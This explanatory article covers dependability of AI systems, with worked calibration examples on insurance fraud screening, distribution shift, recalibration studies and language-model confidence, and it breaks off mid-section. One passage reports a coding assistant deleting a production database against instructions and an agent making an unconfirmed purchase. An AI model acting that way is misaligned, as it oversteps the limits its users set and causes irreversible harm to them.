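# Verifiable dependability of AI systems: calibration under changing conditions, failure surfaces and redress

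## What does it mean for an AI system to be verifiably dependable?

A system is dependable when people can justifiably rely on it, because unacceptable failures are rare enough and there is evidence that they are. The term comes from computer engineering, where it developed in work on aircraft, telephone networks and other settings in which failure has serious consequences. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, including classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, language models, which produce text, and agents, which act through software tools. An AI system is verifiably dependable when outsiders can check that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, that the conditions under which it fails are known, and that people can overrule it and correct its mistakes. An outsider is anyone who did not build the system and has no reason to take the builder's word, such as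 a regulator, a company that buys the system, or a customer whose insurance claim it helped to refuse.

### A system that works and evidence that it works

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the product of an effort that began in 1980 to settle terminology, gives the two standard definitions of dependability. In the older one, a dependable system can deliver service that people are justified in trusting. In the newer one, it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The newer definition exists because every system fails sometimes, so people have to choose how much failure to accept, and they revise that limit. The contract for AAS, an American air traffic control project, at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

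The older definition makes justification part of dependability. Two insurers might run identical copies of a model that screens claims for fraud. One has two years of records comparing the model's flags with what investigators later found, while the other has only the supplier's brochure. Given the same claims, the two copies will make the same errors, but only the insurer with the records has grounds for relying on its copy and evidence to show an outsider. Avižienis and colleagues make the same distinction among engineering methods. Preventing and tolerating faults gives a system the ability to deliver good service, while removing and forecasting faults gives people confidence in that ability.

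Machine learning makes this confidence harder to justify. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes classical assurance as resting on near-complete understanding of how the critical parts work. A trained network learns its behaviour from examples by adjusting millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it behaves as it does. One response is to trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers do understand. For the insurer, a guard could be a fixed rule that the software never refuses a claim above €10,000 without a person's signature. But a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other cars, which itself takes machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the learned parts need some assurance too.

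Skill at a task is not enough to make an AI system dependable either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They measure an agent's reliability separately from its ability, along four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

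Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a checkable claim to have a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence can lapse when the model, its data or its tools change. An auditor could check the claim "Of the private motor claims that version 3 flagged between January and June, investigators confirmed 95%", but not "The fraud model is 95% reliable", which lacks all three elements. Safety engineers assemble checkable claims and the evidence for them into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment.

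### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose the screening model flags ten claims as fraudulent, with a confidence for each, and investigators then determine which claims were fraudulent. For comparison, a constant model flags the same ten claims with 70% confidence in each.

| Claim | Finding | Screening model's confidence | Squared difference | Constant model's confidence | Squared difference |
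|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 4 | fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 5 | fraud | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 6 | fraud | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 7 | fraud | 60% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 8 | honest | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 9 | honest | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
| 10 | honest | 60% | 0.36 | 70% | 0.49 |
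| Mean | | 75% | 0.145 | 70% | 0.21 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Seven of the ten claims were fraudulent, so both models score 70%, and accuracy does not distinguish between them.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. In the textbook illustration, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The screening model misses this standard in both directions. Its flags at 90% were all right, and of its five flags at 60% only two were, which is 40%. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the mismatch into one number. Group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

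ECE = 5/10 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15

The constant model has a single group, with 70% stated and 70% right, so its ECE is zero.

ECE depends on the choice of groups. If all ten of the screening model's flags are in one group, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE drops to 0.05. Underconfidence in one half of the table offsets overconfidence in the other. Ten answers are also far too few for a real check, because in a group of five, one different outcome changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

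Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the absolute confidence levels. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The table contains 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. The screening model orders 15 of them correctly and ties on 6, so its AUROC is (15 + 6 × 0.5)/21, or about 0.86. The constant model ties on all 21, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from assigning confidence at random.

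The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where fraud counts as 1 and honesty as 0. Lower is better. It comes to 0.145 for the screening model and 0.21 for the constant one, so the model with perfect calibration loses. A partition that Allan Murphy published in 1973, now standard according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), explains why:

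- Start from what the base rate alone would give: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
- Subtract the credit for sorting, the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate. For the screening model both groups lie 0.3 away, so the credit is 0.09.
- Add the penalty for miscalibration, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy: (0.1² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.025.

That makes 0.21 − 0.09 + 0.025 = 0.145. The constant model has no penalty and no credit.

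Anyone who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, will therefore be perfectly calibrated on those cases but, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, completely uninformative. Miscalibration is also easier to repair than a lack of information. If the insurer read the screening model's "90%" as 100% and its "60%" as 40% on these ten claims, the miscalibration penalty would vanish and the Brier score would fall to 0.12. Relabelling can't help the constant model in this way, because it gives every claim the same probability.

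Calibration is still useful on its own. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, describes it as knowing how many events will occur without knowing which. With the constant model, an insurer could budget for seven frauds in every ten flagged claims but could not decide where to send an investigator. Höltgen adds that such a count helps only if each event matters equally. A model could be overconfident about €50,000 claims and underconfident about €500 claims, be calibrated across all claims, and still do most of its harm on the larger ones. It therefore helps to check calibration separately among cases with similar stakes.

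Discrimination makes selective prediction possible: a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the case over, as when a diagnostic network passes an uncertain scan to a doctor. With the threshold at 80%, the screening model decides claims 1 to 5 itself, all correctly, and sends the other five to investigators. Its served share, the share of cases it answers itself, is 50%. No threshold helps the constant model, because it serves either all ten claims, three of them wrongly, or none. Pan and colleagues argue that a system that abstains or escalates when it lacks support for an answer has behaved reliably, so such a handover should not count as a failure.

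### Three ways in which conditions change

The table covers only claims that investigators have already settled. Using its figures for next year's claims assumes that the new claims will resemble the settled ones, and the repair methods that Guo and colleagues tested depend on the same assumption. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or check a system and the data it receives in use.

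If *x* is the features of a claim and *y* is whether the claim is fraudulent or honest, their joint distribution P(x, y) can be factored as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the insurer takes over a rural competitor and starts to receive tractor claims. A claim with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the model was trained on few claims of this type.

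In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of features given the outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. For example, if a recession leads more people to commit fraud using the same methods, fraudulent claims become more common but look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift. It is the natural assumption when the outcome causes the features. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diseases causing symptoms. Fraud similarly affects the features of a claim.

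In concept shift, the relation P(y|x) changes. For example, a court might rule that concealing earlier damage to a car counts as fraud. The same claims would still arrive in the same proportions, but the right answer for some of them would change. This is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what the model learned to estimate.

Real changes mix the three kinds of shift, and a crude statistic cannot separate them. If the new tractor claims are of a type with more fraud, the insurer's overall fraud rate rises even under pure covariate shift. A manager who sees only that rate cannot tell whether customers have become less honest or the company has different customers.

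### Failure surfaces

A failure surface is the boundary between the operating conditions under which a system meets its requirement and those under which it does not. For the fraud model, the conditions might be claim size, photograph quality and months since training, and the requirement might be that 95% of flags are right.

The term "failure surface" comes from reliability engineering. Structural engineers describe a bridge or a machine part by a function g(x) of uncertain inputs such as load and material strength, usually defined so that negative values mean failure. The failure surface is the set of points where g(x) = 0. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) calls it "the boundary between the safe and failure domains". Ansys' *Definition of the Reliability Problem*, documentation for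 engineering software, counts as failure any state that violates a quality, serviceability or safety requirement, so a structure can fail without collapsing.

Machine learning has no agreed meaning for "failure surface". Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, come close to the engineers' sense when they narrow a gap between two parked cars step by step to find the width at which a driving agent's behaviour changes. Because the same agent at the same width may get through on one run and scrape a car on the next, they define the "failure boundary" as the point where a probability crosses one half. They draw two such boundaries for each agent, one for attempting the gap and one for passing it cleanly. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use "failure landscape" to mean a taxonomy of the types of error a language model makes, with no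 boundary. Anyone who reports a failure surface for an AI system therefore has to say which conditions vary, what counts as failure, and how often the system must succeed to be on the right side of the boundary. The usual way to declare the intended safe side in advance is an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work.

### Human seniority and redress

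Human seniority means that people have the authority, information and time to overrule the system. A claims handler who may reverse any flag, but has forty seconds for each and sees only the word "fraud", has the authority but not the information or time. This matters in law because many rules require a person to approve high-stakes automated decisions and assume that this person is able to intervene. An essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology calls that assumption false.

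Redress is the means by which someone affected by a decision can have it reviewed, reversed and made good. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and note that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. That describes an insurance claimant fairly well, since the insurer, not the customer, chose the fraud model. Reversing the decision may also fall short of redress. If a customer wins after eight months without a car, correcting the file does not repay the taxi fares from those months.

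### Why each part needs the others

Confidence figures mean little outside the conditions in which someone checked them, so calibration needs a map of known conditions. That map is never complete. Avižienis and colleagues warn that the description of a system's use environment can contain omissions, and Fraunhofer IESE's *Dependable AI* notes that AI developers often cannot fully describe the requirements. Systematic search helps but does not find every failure. Gerasimov and Vořechovský say their search algorithm may miss a small region of failure if all the test points around it pass. The algorithm also works best with no more than eight input variables, and an insurance claim with photographs and free text has far more.

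Some errors will therefore get through, and people have to be able to correct them afterwards. Correction alone is not enough, however, because many people never appeal, and if reviewers had to re-examine every claim, there would be little reason to use the model.

The parts can fail together. A farmer files an honest claim for a tractor, and the model flags it as fraud with 90% confidence. The model has processed few tractor claims, so there is no track record for judging whether the 90% is reliable. Nobody thought to list tractors among the conditions where the model fails. Investigators review only cases where the model's confidence is below a threshold, and 90% is above it, so nobody reviews this claim. The farmer's appeal is the only check left. If it succeeds, it may also be how the insurer first learns that the model does badly on tractor claims.

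## Why does a calibrated model lose its calibration when conditions change?

Calibration depends on both a model's scores and the cases it receives, so a model can lose calibration without changing. Suppose the insurer's model now gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of fraud. The rule that turns a claim into a score stays fixed after training, but the share of fraud among claims with a given score can change, because it depends on how common fraud is, which claims people file and what counts as fraud.

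### Label shift: the same kind of fraud, more often

In an example set of 1,000 old claims, 100 were fraudulent. The model gave 100 of the 1,000 a score of 0.30, and 30 of these were fraudulent, as calibration requires. It therefore gave this score to 30 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 70 of the 900 honest ones.

The next year, fraud rises from 10% to 35% of claims, but fraudulent claims look the same as before, and so do honest ones. Of 1,000 new claims, 350 are fraudulent and 650 are honest. The model again gives a score of 0.30 to 30% of the fraudulent claims (105) and 7.8% of the honest ones (about 50.6). So 105 of the roughly 155.6 claims scored at 0.30 are now fraudulent, and their score should be 0.675.

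Bayes' theorem turns this count into a rule for every score. It is simplest in odds, the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty:

P(fraud|x) / P(honest|x) = [P(x|fraud) / P(x|honest)] × [P(fraud) / P(honest)]

Label shift leaves the first bracket alone and changes only the second. The corrected odds are therefore the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones:

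(0.30/0.70) × (0.35/0.65) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.429 × 4.85 = 2.08

Odds of 2.08 correspond to a probability of 2.08/3.08, or 0.675. The factor of 4.85 applies to every claim, so a claim the model scores at about 0.17 now has an even chance of being fraudulent. If the insurer investigates only claims scored above 0.50, it will skip those scored between 0.17 and 0.50, which are now more likely fraudulent than not.

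A better model would not have prevented this loss of calibration. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier, whose scores are the true probabilities on the old data, needs correcting once the base rate changes.

The correction depends on the old scores being right. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), it doesn't change the size of an error in the logarithm of the odds. If only 20% of the old claims scored at 0.30 were fraudulent, the new figure should be 0.55, not 0.675, so the gap in probability grows from 10 percentage points to nearly 13. The correction also depends on the shift being pure label shift, which can be partly checked. Multiplying all odds by one factor keeps the claims in the same order, and *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows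 that under label shift the area under the ROC curve must stay the same. A clear change in that area means the shift isn't pure label shift, but an unchanged area isn't enough to confirm that it is.

The insurer also needs to know the new base rate, but investigators may take months to settle claims. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) revived an older method by Saerens and colleagues that can estimate this rate from unsettled claims. The method corrects the scores using a guessed base rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. It assumes calibrated scores, which modern networks often don't produce, so Alexandari and colleagues calibrate the network first.

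How much this matters in practice depends on how well calibrated the scores were before the shift. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled five labelled text datasets so that only the class frequencies changed. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over user-defined options, with a classifier trained for each task. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, the increase in Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was within one percentage point of the trained classifier's on every dataset. The estimation method cut Jev's ECE under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. But Jev's ECE on those tasks was already 9.5 and 27.9 points without any shift, and recalibration on labelled examples reduced it far more.

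### Covariate shift: errors that no longer cancel

Suppose the insurer looks at every flag the model raised with 80% confidence and finds that 80% were right. Among car claims the figure was 85%, and among tractor claims 70%. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* uses these percentages for two demographic groups.) Two thirds of the flags concerned cars, so the errors cancelled:

2/3 × 85% + 1/3 × 70% = 80%

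After the insurer buys its rural competitor, two thirds of the flags concern tractors:

1/3 × 85% + 2/3 × 70% = 75%

The model is as accurate as before on both cars and tractors, but its 80% scores are now five points too high. It was already overconfident on tractors, and the old mix of claims hid this. A model with the right score for every type of claim would have stayed calibrated under any mix. Covariate shift exposes errors that a model already has, while label shift makes even a perfect model miscalibrated.

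One remedy is importance weighting, which counts each old tractor claim more heavily so that the old data match the new mix of claims. In the example, this gives the correct 75%. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), weighting requires that the relation between features and outcomes be the same in the old and new data, and that the old data contain every type of case that now comes in. With only ten old tractor claims, the estimate is very unreliable, and with none, weighting is impossible.

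Models also tend to perform worst on new kinds of input, because they had few such examples to learn from. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trained image classifiers on some subtypes of broad categories and tested them on others, which is like teaching a network "dog" from terriers and then testing it on greyhounds. On one dataset, the ECE was 2.5 points on familiar subtypes and 21.7 on unfamiliar ones.

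### Concept shift: the same inputs, different answers

Now suppose 100 claims each score 0.20, and 20 of them are fraudulent. If 15 of the other 80 customers concealed earlier damage and a court rules that this is fraud, the correct score rises to 0.35, but the claims and the scores the model gives them stay the same.

This makes concept shift harder to notice than the other two. Under covariate shift, the tractors show up in the data. Under label shift, the features typical of fraud become more frequent, so the insurer can estimate the new base rate from unsettled claims. After the court's ruling, the insurer could monitor every input and score and find no difference, so it has to wait for outcomes decided under the new rule to detect the shift.

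The odds correction, which multiplies all odds by the same factor, would not restore calibration either. An insurer that applied it after seeing its fraud rate rise would raise the scores even of customers who had no earlier damage to conceal.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Engineers usually calibrate a network by adjusting its output without changing the network itself. They collect labelled cases that the network did not train on, compare its confidence with the outcomes, and fit a function that maps its original confidence to a corrected value.

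Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues made the standard calibration method in 2017, fits a single number, the temperature *T*. A classifier's last layer produces a value for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by *T* before that conversion, with *T* chosen to make the known outcomes as probable as possible. For two classes, this takes the *T*-th root of the odds. At *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75 because its odds fall from 9 to 3, and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.55. A temperature above 1 lowers all confidences, and one below 1 raises them. The most probable class stays the same, so no prediction changes.

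Isotonic regression assumes only that higher scores should not get lower corrected values. It fits a step function to the outcomes. If cases scored 0.75 are right less often than cases scored 0.70, it merges the two groups and gives both the same value. Reading the screening model's "90%" as 100% and its "60%" as 40%, as in the table of ten claims, was a small example of isotonic regression. The method can raise some scores and lower others, but it needs more data because it has to estimate many steps.

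Both functions take only the score as input, so they map 0.30 to the same value a year later as on the day they were fitted, even if the share of fraud at that score has risen from 30% to 67.5%. Temperature scaling could not express this change at any temperature, because it always leaves 0.50 at 0.50 and keeps 0.30 below 0.50, whereas the rise in fraud requires moving 0.50 to 0.83 and 0.30 to 0.675. A staircase could contain the right values, but only if someone refitted it to new claims with known outcomes.

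*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) analyses networks that classify the members of a graph, such as users linked to other users. In a simplified network calibrated on old data, a prediction with log-odds *t* has log-odds κ*t* of being right. On the old data, κ is 1. If new data are noisier, κ drops below 1 and the network becomes overconfident. At κ = 0.5, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 1/κ, here 2, restores calibration. This temperature can't be estimated from any amount of old data, because the network was calibrated to make κ equal 1 on that data.

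Bahi then added noise to the features of five real graphs and compared the ECE under two temperatures, one fitted to old data and one fitted to labels from the noisy data:

| Graph | No correction | Temperature from old data | Temperature from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
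| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The old temperature improved calibration on four graphs, presumably because some of the error was there before the noise, and worsened it on the fifth. With the right value, a single temperature was enough on every graph, so new labels mattered more for these networks than a better formula. This holds for noise that affects the whole graph equally, but if only half the graph changes, no single temperature suits both halves.

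### What helps under real shifts

Researchers saw the problem in experiments well before this analysis. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that temperature scaling works on data like the old data but often fails under even moderate shift, as Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Accuracy*. Calibration got worse even where accuracy partly held up. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the 2019 study and its best-known successors changed the inputs but not the labels, so they provide little evidence about concept shift.

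Many of the early tests also used artificial damage such as blurred or noisy pictures. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied shifts that happen in practice. They trained 420 models on eight imaging tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs, tissue slides and ordinary photographs. A model might be trained on images from one make of mammography scanner and tested on images from several others, or trained on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two more. They tested five ways of training a network in combination with ten ways of correcting it afterwards.

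A foundation model is a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images. Models that started from one were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on the original data and after the shift, whatever else the researchers did. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, so size does not explain the advantage.

Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several models (here three), also helped. If the models give an unfamiliar image's top class probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.75, so their disagreement lowers the confidence without anyone having to detect the shift. Averaging doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. Under shift, applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better than applying it to the ensemble afterwards, but the reverse was true on several of the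 original test sets. A likely reason is that averaging makes the ensemble too cautious on the old data, so a temperature fitted to the ensemble on that data removes caution that is useful under shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as the real images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. With these pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more elaborate method designed for shifts, even on medical scans that look nothing like textures. Once the textures were added, the choice of method made no significant difference. The same temperature has to fit the model's confidence to its accuracy on the real images and bring its predictions on the textures close to uniform, so the fitted temperature tends to be higher. A higher temperature makes the model less confident on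 every input, which helps because most shifts cause overconfidence.

That caution can make calibration worse. On five of the eight tasks, better calibration after the shift went with worse calibration on the original data, where the texture-trained corrections sometimes did substantially worse. For ensembles, which are already more cautious, adding textures often worsened calibration even under shift.

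Other remedies were less useful. For models trained from scratch, combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation, two training techniques that penalise overconfidence, gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight tasks and halved it on two. But after correction, no training method consistently beat ordinary training. A method that adjusts the temperature for each image according to its distance from familiar ones had mixed effects, with large gains on mammograms and losses on tissue slides.

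### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues report a case where the standard correction, temperature scaling, did nothing. They took 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each to recognise land types. They fitted the temperatures on 400 clear images per dataset, then added synthetic cloud to the test images at five levels of severity.

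On clear images, the encoders built for satellite data had an average ECE of 0.034. At the third level of cloud, it was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. General-purpose encoders went from 0.241 to 0.251. The satellite encoders had so little calibration error on clear images that the fitted temperature must have stayed near 1, which leaves confidences almost unchanged. Meanwhile, average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%.

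The encoders' calibration ranking on clear images also gave almost no information about their ranking under cloud, so it was little help in choosing an encoder.

The satellite encoders may have done worse because their features are too stable. When inputs were corrupted, their features changed less than those of general-purpose encoders, and confidence stayed high while accuracy fell. Lehmann and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because the two groups also differ in size and design, and one satellite encoder with very stable features was the least overconfident of all.

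Ensembles helped only partly here. Each had five classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so they could disagree less than the separately trained networks of Roschewitz and colleagues. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, the same trade-off as with the textures.

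Discrimination also got worse. On clear images, discarding the least confident tenth of the answers raised accuracy on the rest, but under heavy cloud the gain shrank to about zero. Relabelling the scores cannot fix this. The loss also limits methods that need the order of scores to survive the shift. For example, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets each image's temperature by the rank of its confidence.

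The cloud was synthetic and the encoders stayed frozen, so fully retrained models might behave differently in real weather. Thick cloud also causes more than a covariate shift, because when it hides the ground, the image no longer determines the answer and the relation between input and outcome changes too.

### From simulation to a real arena

A fixed correction can still work in new conditions if the error it corrects persists. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues studied two vision models for search-and-rescue robots. They fitted corrections on simulated images of a disaster arena and applied them unchanged to photographs of the physical arena. One model, BCPNN, classifies small patches of terrain. The other, from the widely used YOLO family, outlines objects and surfaces and leaves pixels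 unlabelled when its confidence is too low.

| ECE on real photographs | BCPNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.403 | 0.035 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.248 |

Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both helped BCPNN and both harmed YOLO, so the choice of method does not explain the difference. BCPNN was about equally overconfident on simulated patches and real ones. Its average confidence was close to 99% on both, but it was right on 60% of the simulated patches and 58% of the real ones. A correction fitted in simulation to lower 99% to about 60% was therefore nearly right for the photographs.

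YOLO was badly overconfident on simulated images, but its high confidence on photographs was justified. On the simulated images, it was right on 54% of the pixels that counted towards the score, so the fitted temperature was very high, about 19. On the photographs, it labelled far fewer pixels, with confidence near 1, and was right on 98.5% of those that counted. Applying the same temperature to the photographs lowered that confidence to roughly a third.

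YOLO's uncorrected 0.035 describes only a few easy pixels, because its served share fell from 6% of pixels in simulation to 1% on the photographs. The figure is therefore no reason to choose YOLO either. The evidence comes from one arena and 72 real test images, but Argüello Ron and colleagues conclude from it that a correction should be tried on labelled data from the real setting before anyone relies on it there, and the other experiments support this rule.

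## How well do today's language models and agents know when they are wrong?

A classifier produces a confidence figure with every answer, but a language model produces text. Anyone who wants a confidence figure from a language model has to choose how to get it, and different methods give different figures. Suppose a claims handler at the insurer asks a language model whether a policy covers hail damage, and it answers "Yes".

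### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. But this probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. Suppose a model is asked whether a repair is covered by a warranty, and would write "Yes" 50% of the time and "It is covered" 40% of the time. It gives the same answer 90% of the time, but neither wording has a probability above 50%. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. Users of many commercial models cannot see token probabilities at all.

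Another way is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so comparing the answers would have shown that the model was guessing. This method doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least one of these wrong answers appeared five or more times. Asking ten times also costs about ten times as much as asking once.

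The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any model, but the percentage is generated text and may reflect the phrasing of the request or patterns learned in training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected ten responses per question from three small models on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence.

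No single way of measuring a model's confidence is always best at predicting whether it is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on five maths benchmarks. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80, while the confidence percentages it stated reached only 0.61. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that training can reverse this order. Before training, the spread of a small agent's token probabilities predicted its success better than its stated confidence did. After the agent learned to forecast its own success in a simulated online shop, its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85, while the token measure fell to 0.43, worse than chance.

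### Why guessing pays

Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. It could still learn to answer "I don't know", but they argue that the usual ways of grading models discourage this.

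Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore raises a model's expected score, so a model that guesses when unsure scores higher on average than an otherwise identical model that abstains.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*, which is positive only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *k*. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give the penalty in Kalai and colleagues' scheme as *t*/(1 − *t*), which makes answering worthwhile only when *p* is above a chosen threshold *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points:

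| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention, because a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. This change would remove a reason to guess, but it wouldn't make a model's confidence accurate. A model that estimates a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 60% would still answer and lose points.

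### Training on answers that a computer can check

After the first stage, developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in maths and programming. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The reward is usually one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, as on the benchmarks.

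Ma and colleagues explain why this can cause overconfidence. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct answers, and there is no reward for keeping some probability on alternatives, so training pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1. On a new problem, the probabilities may be just as extreme even if the answer is wrong.

When they trained Qwen3-8B in this way, its average token-based confidence on problems from a 2024 maths competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The averages across all five maths benchmarks are more mixed:

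| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated percentage, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated percentage, after training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The overconfidence column measures the gap between confidence and accuracy only in groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. Some of its values are higher than the ECE, so it is presumably an average over those groups alone. Overconfidence rose for token probabilities but fell for stated percentages. ECE fell for both, partly because accuracy rose 11 points. The clearest loss was in discrimination, which got worse on both measures. After training, the stated percentage was barely better than chance at distinguishing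 wrong answers from right ones.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to reward a model for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the answer's Brier score from the usual reward. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01.

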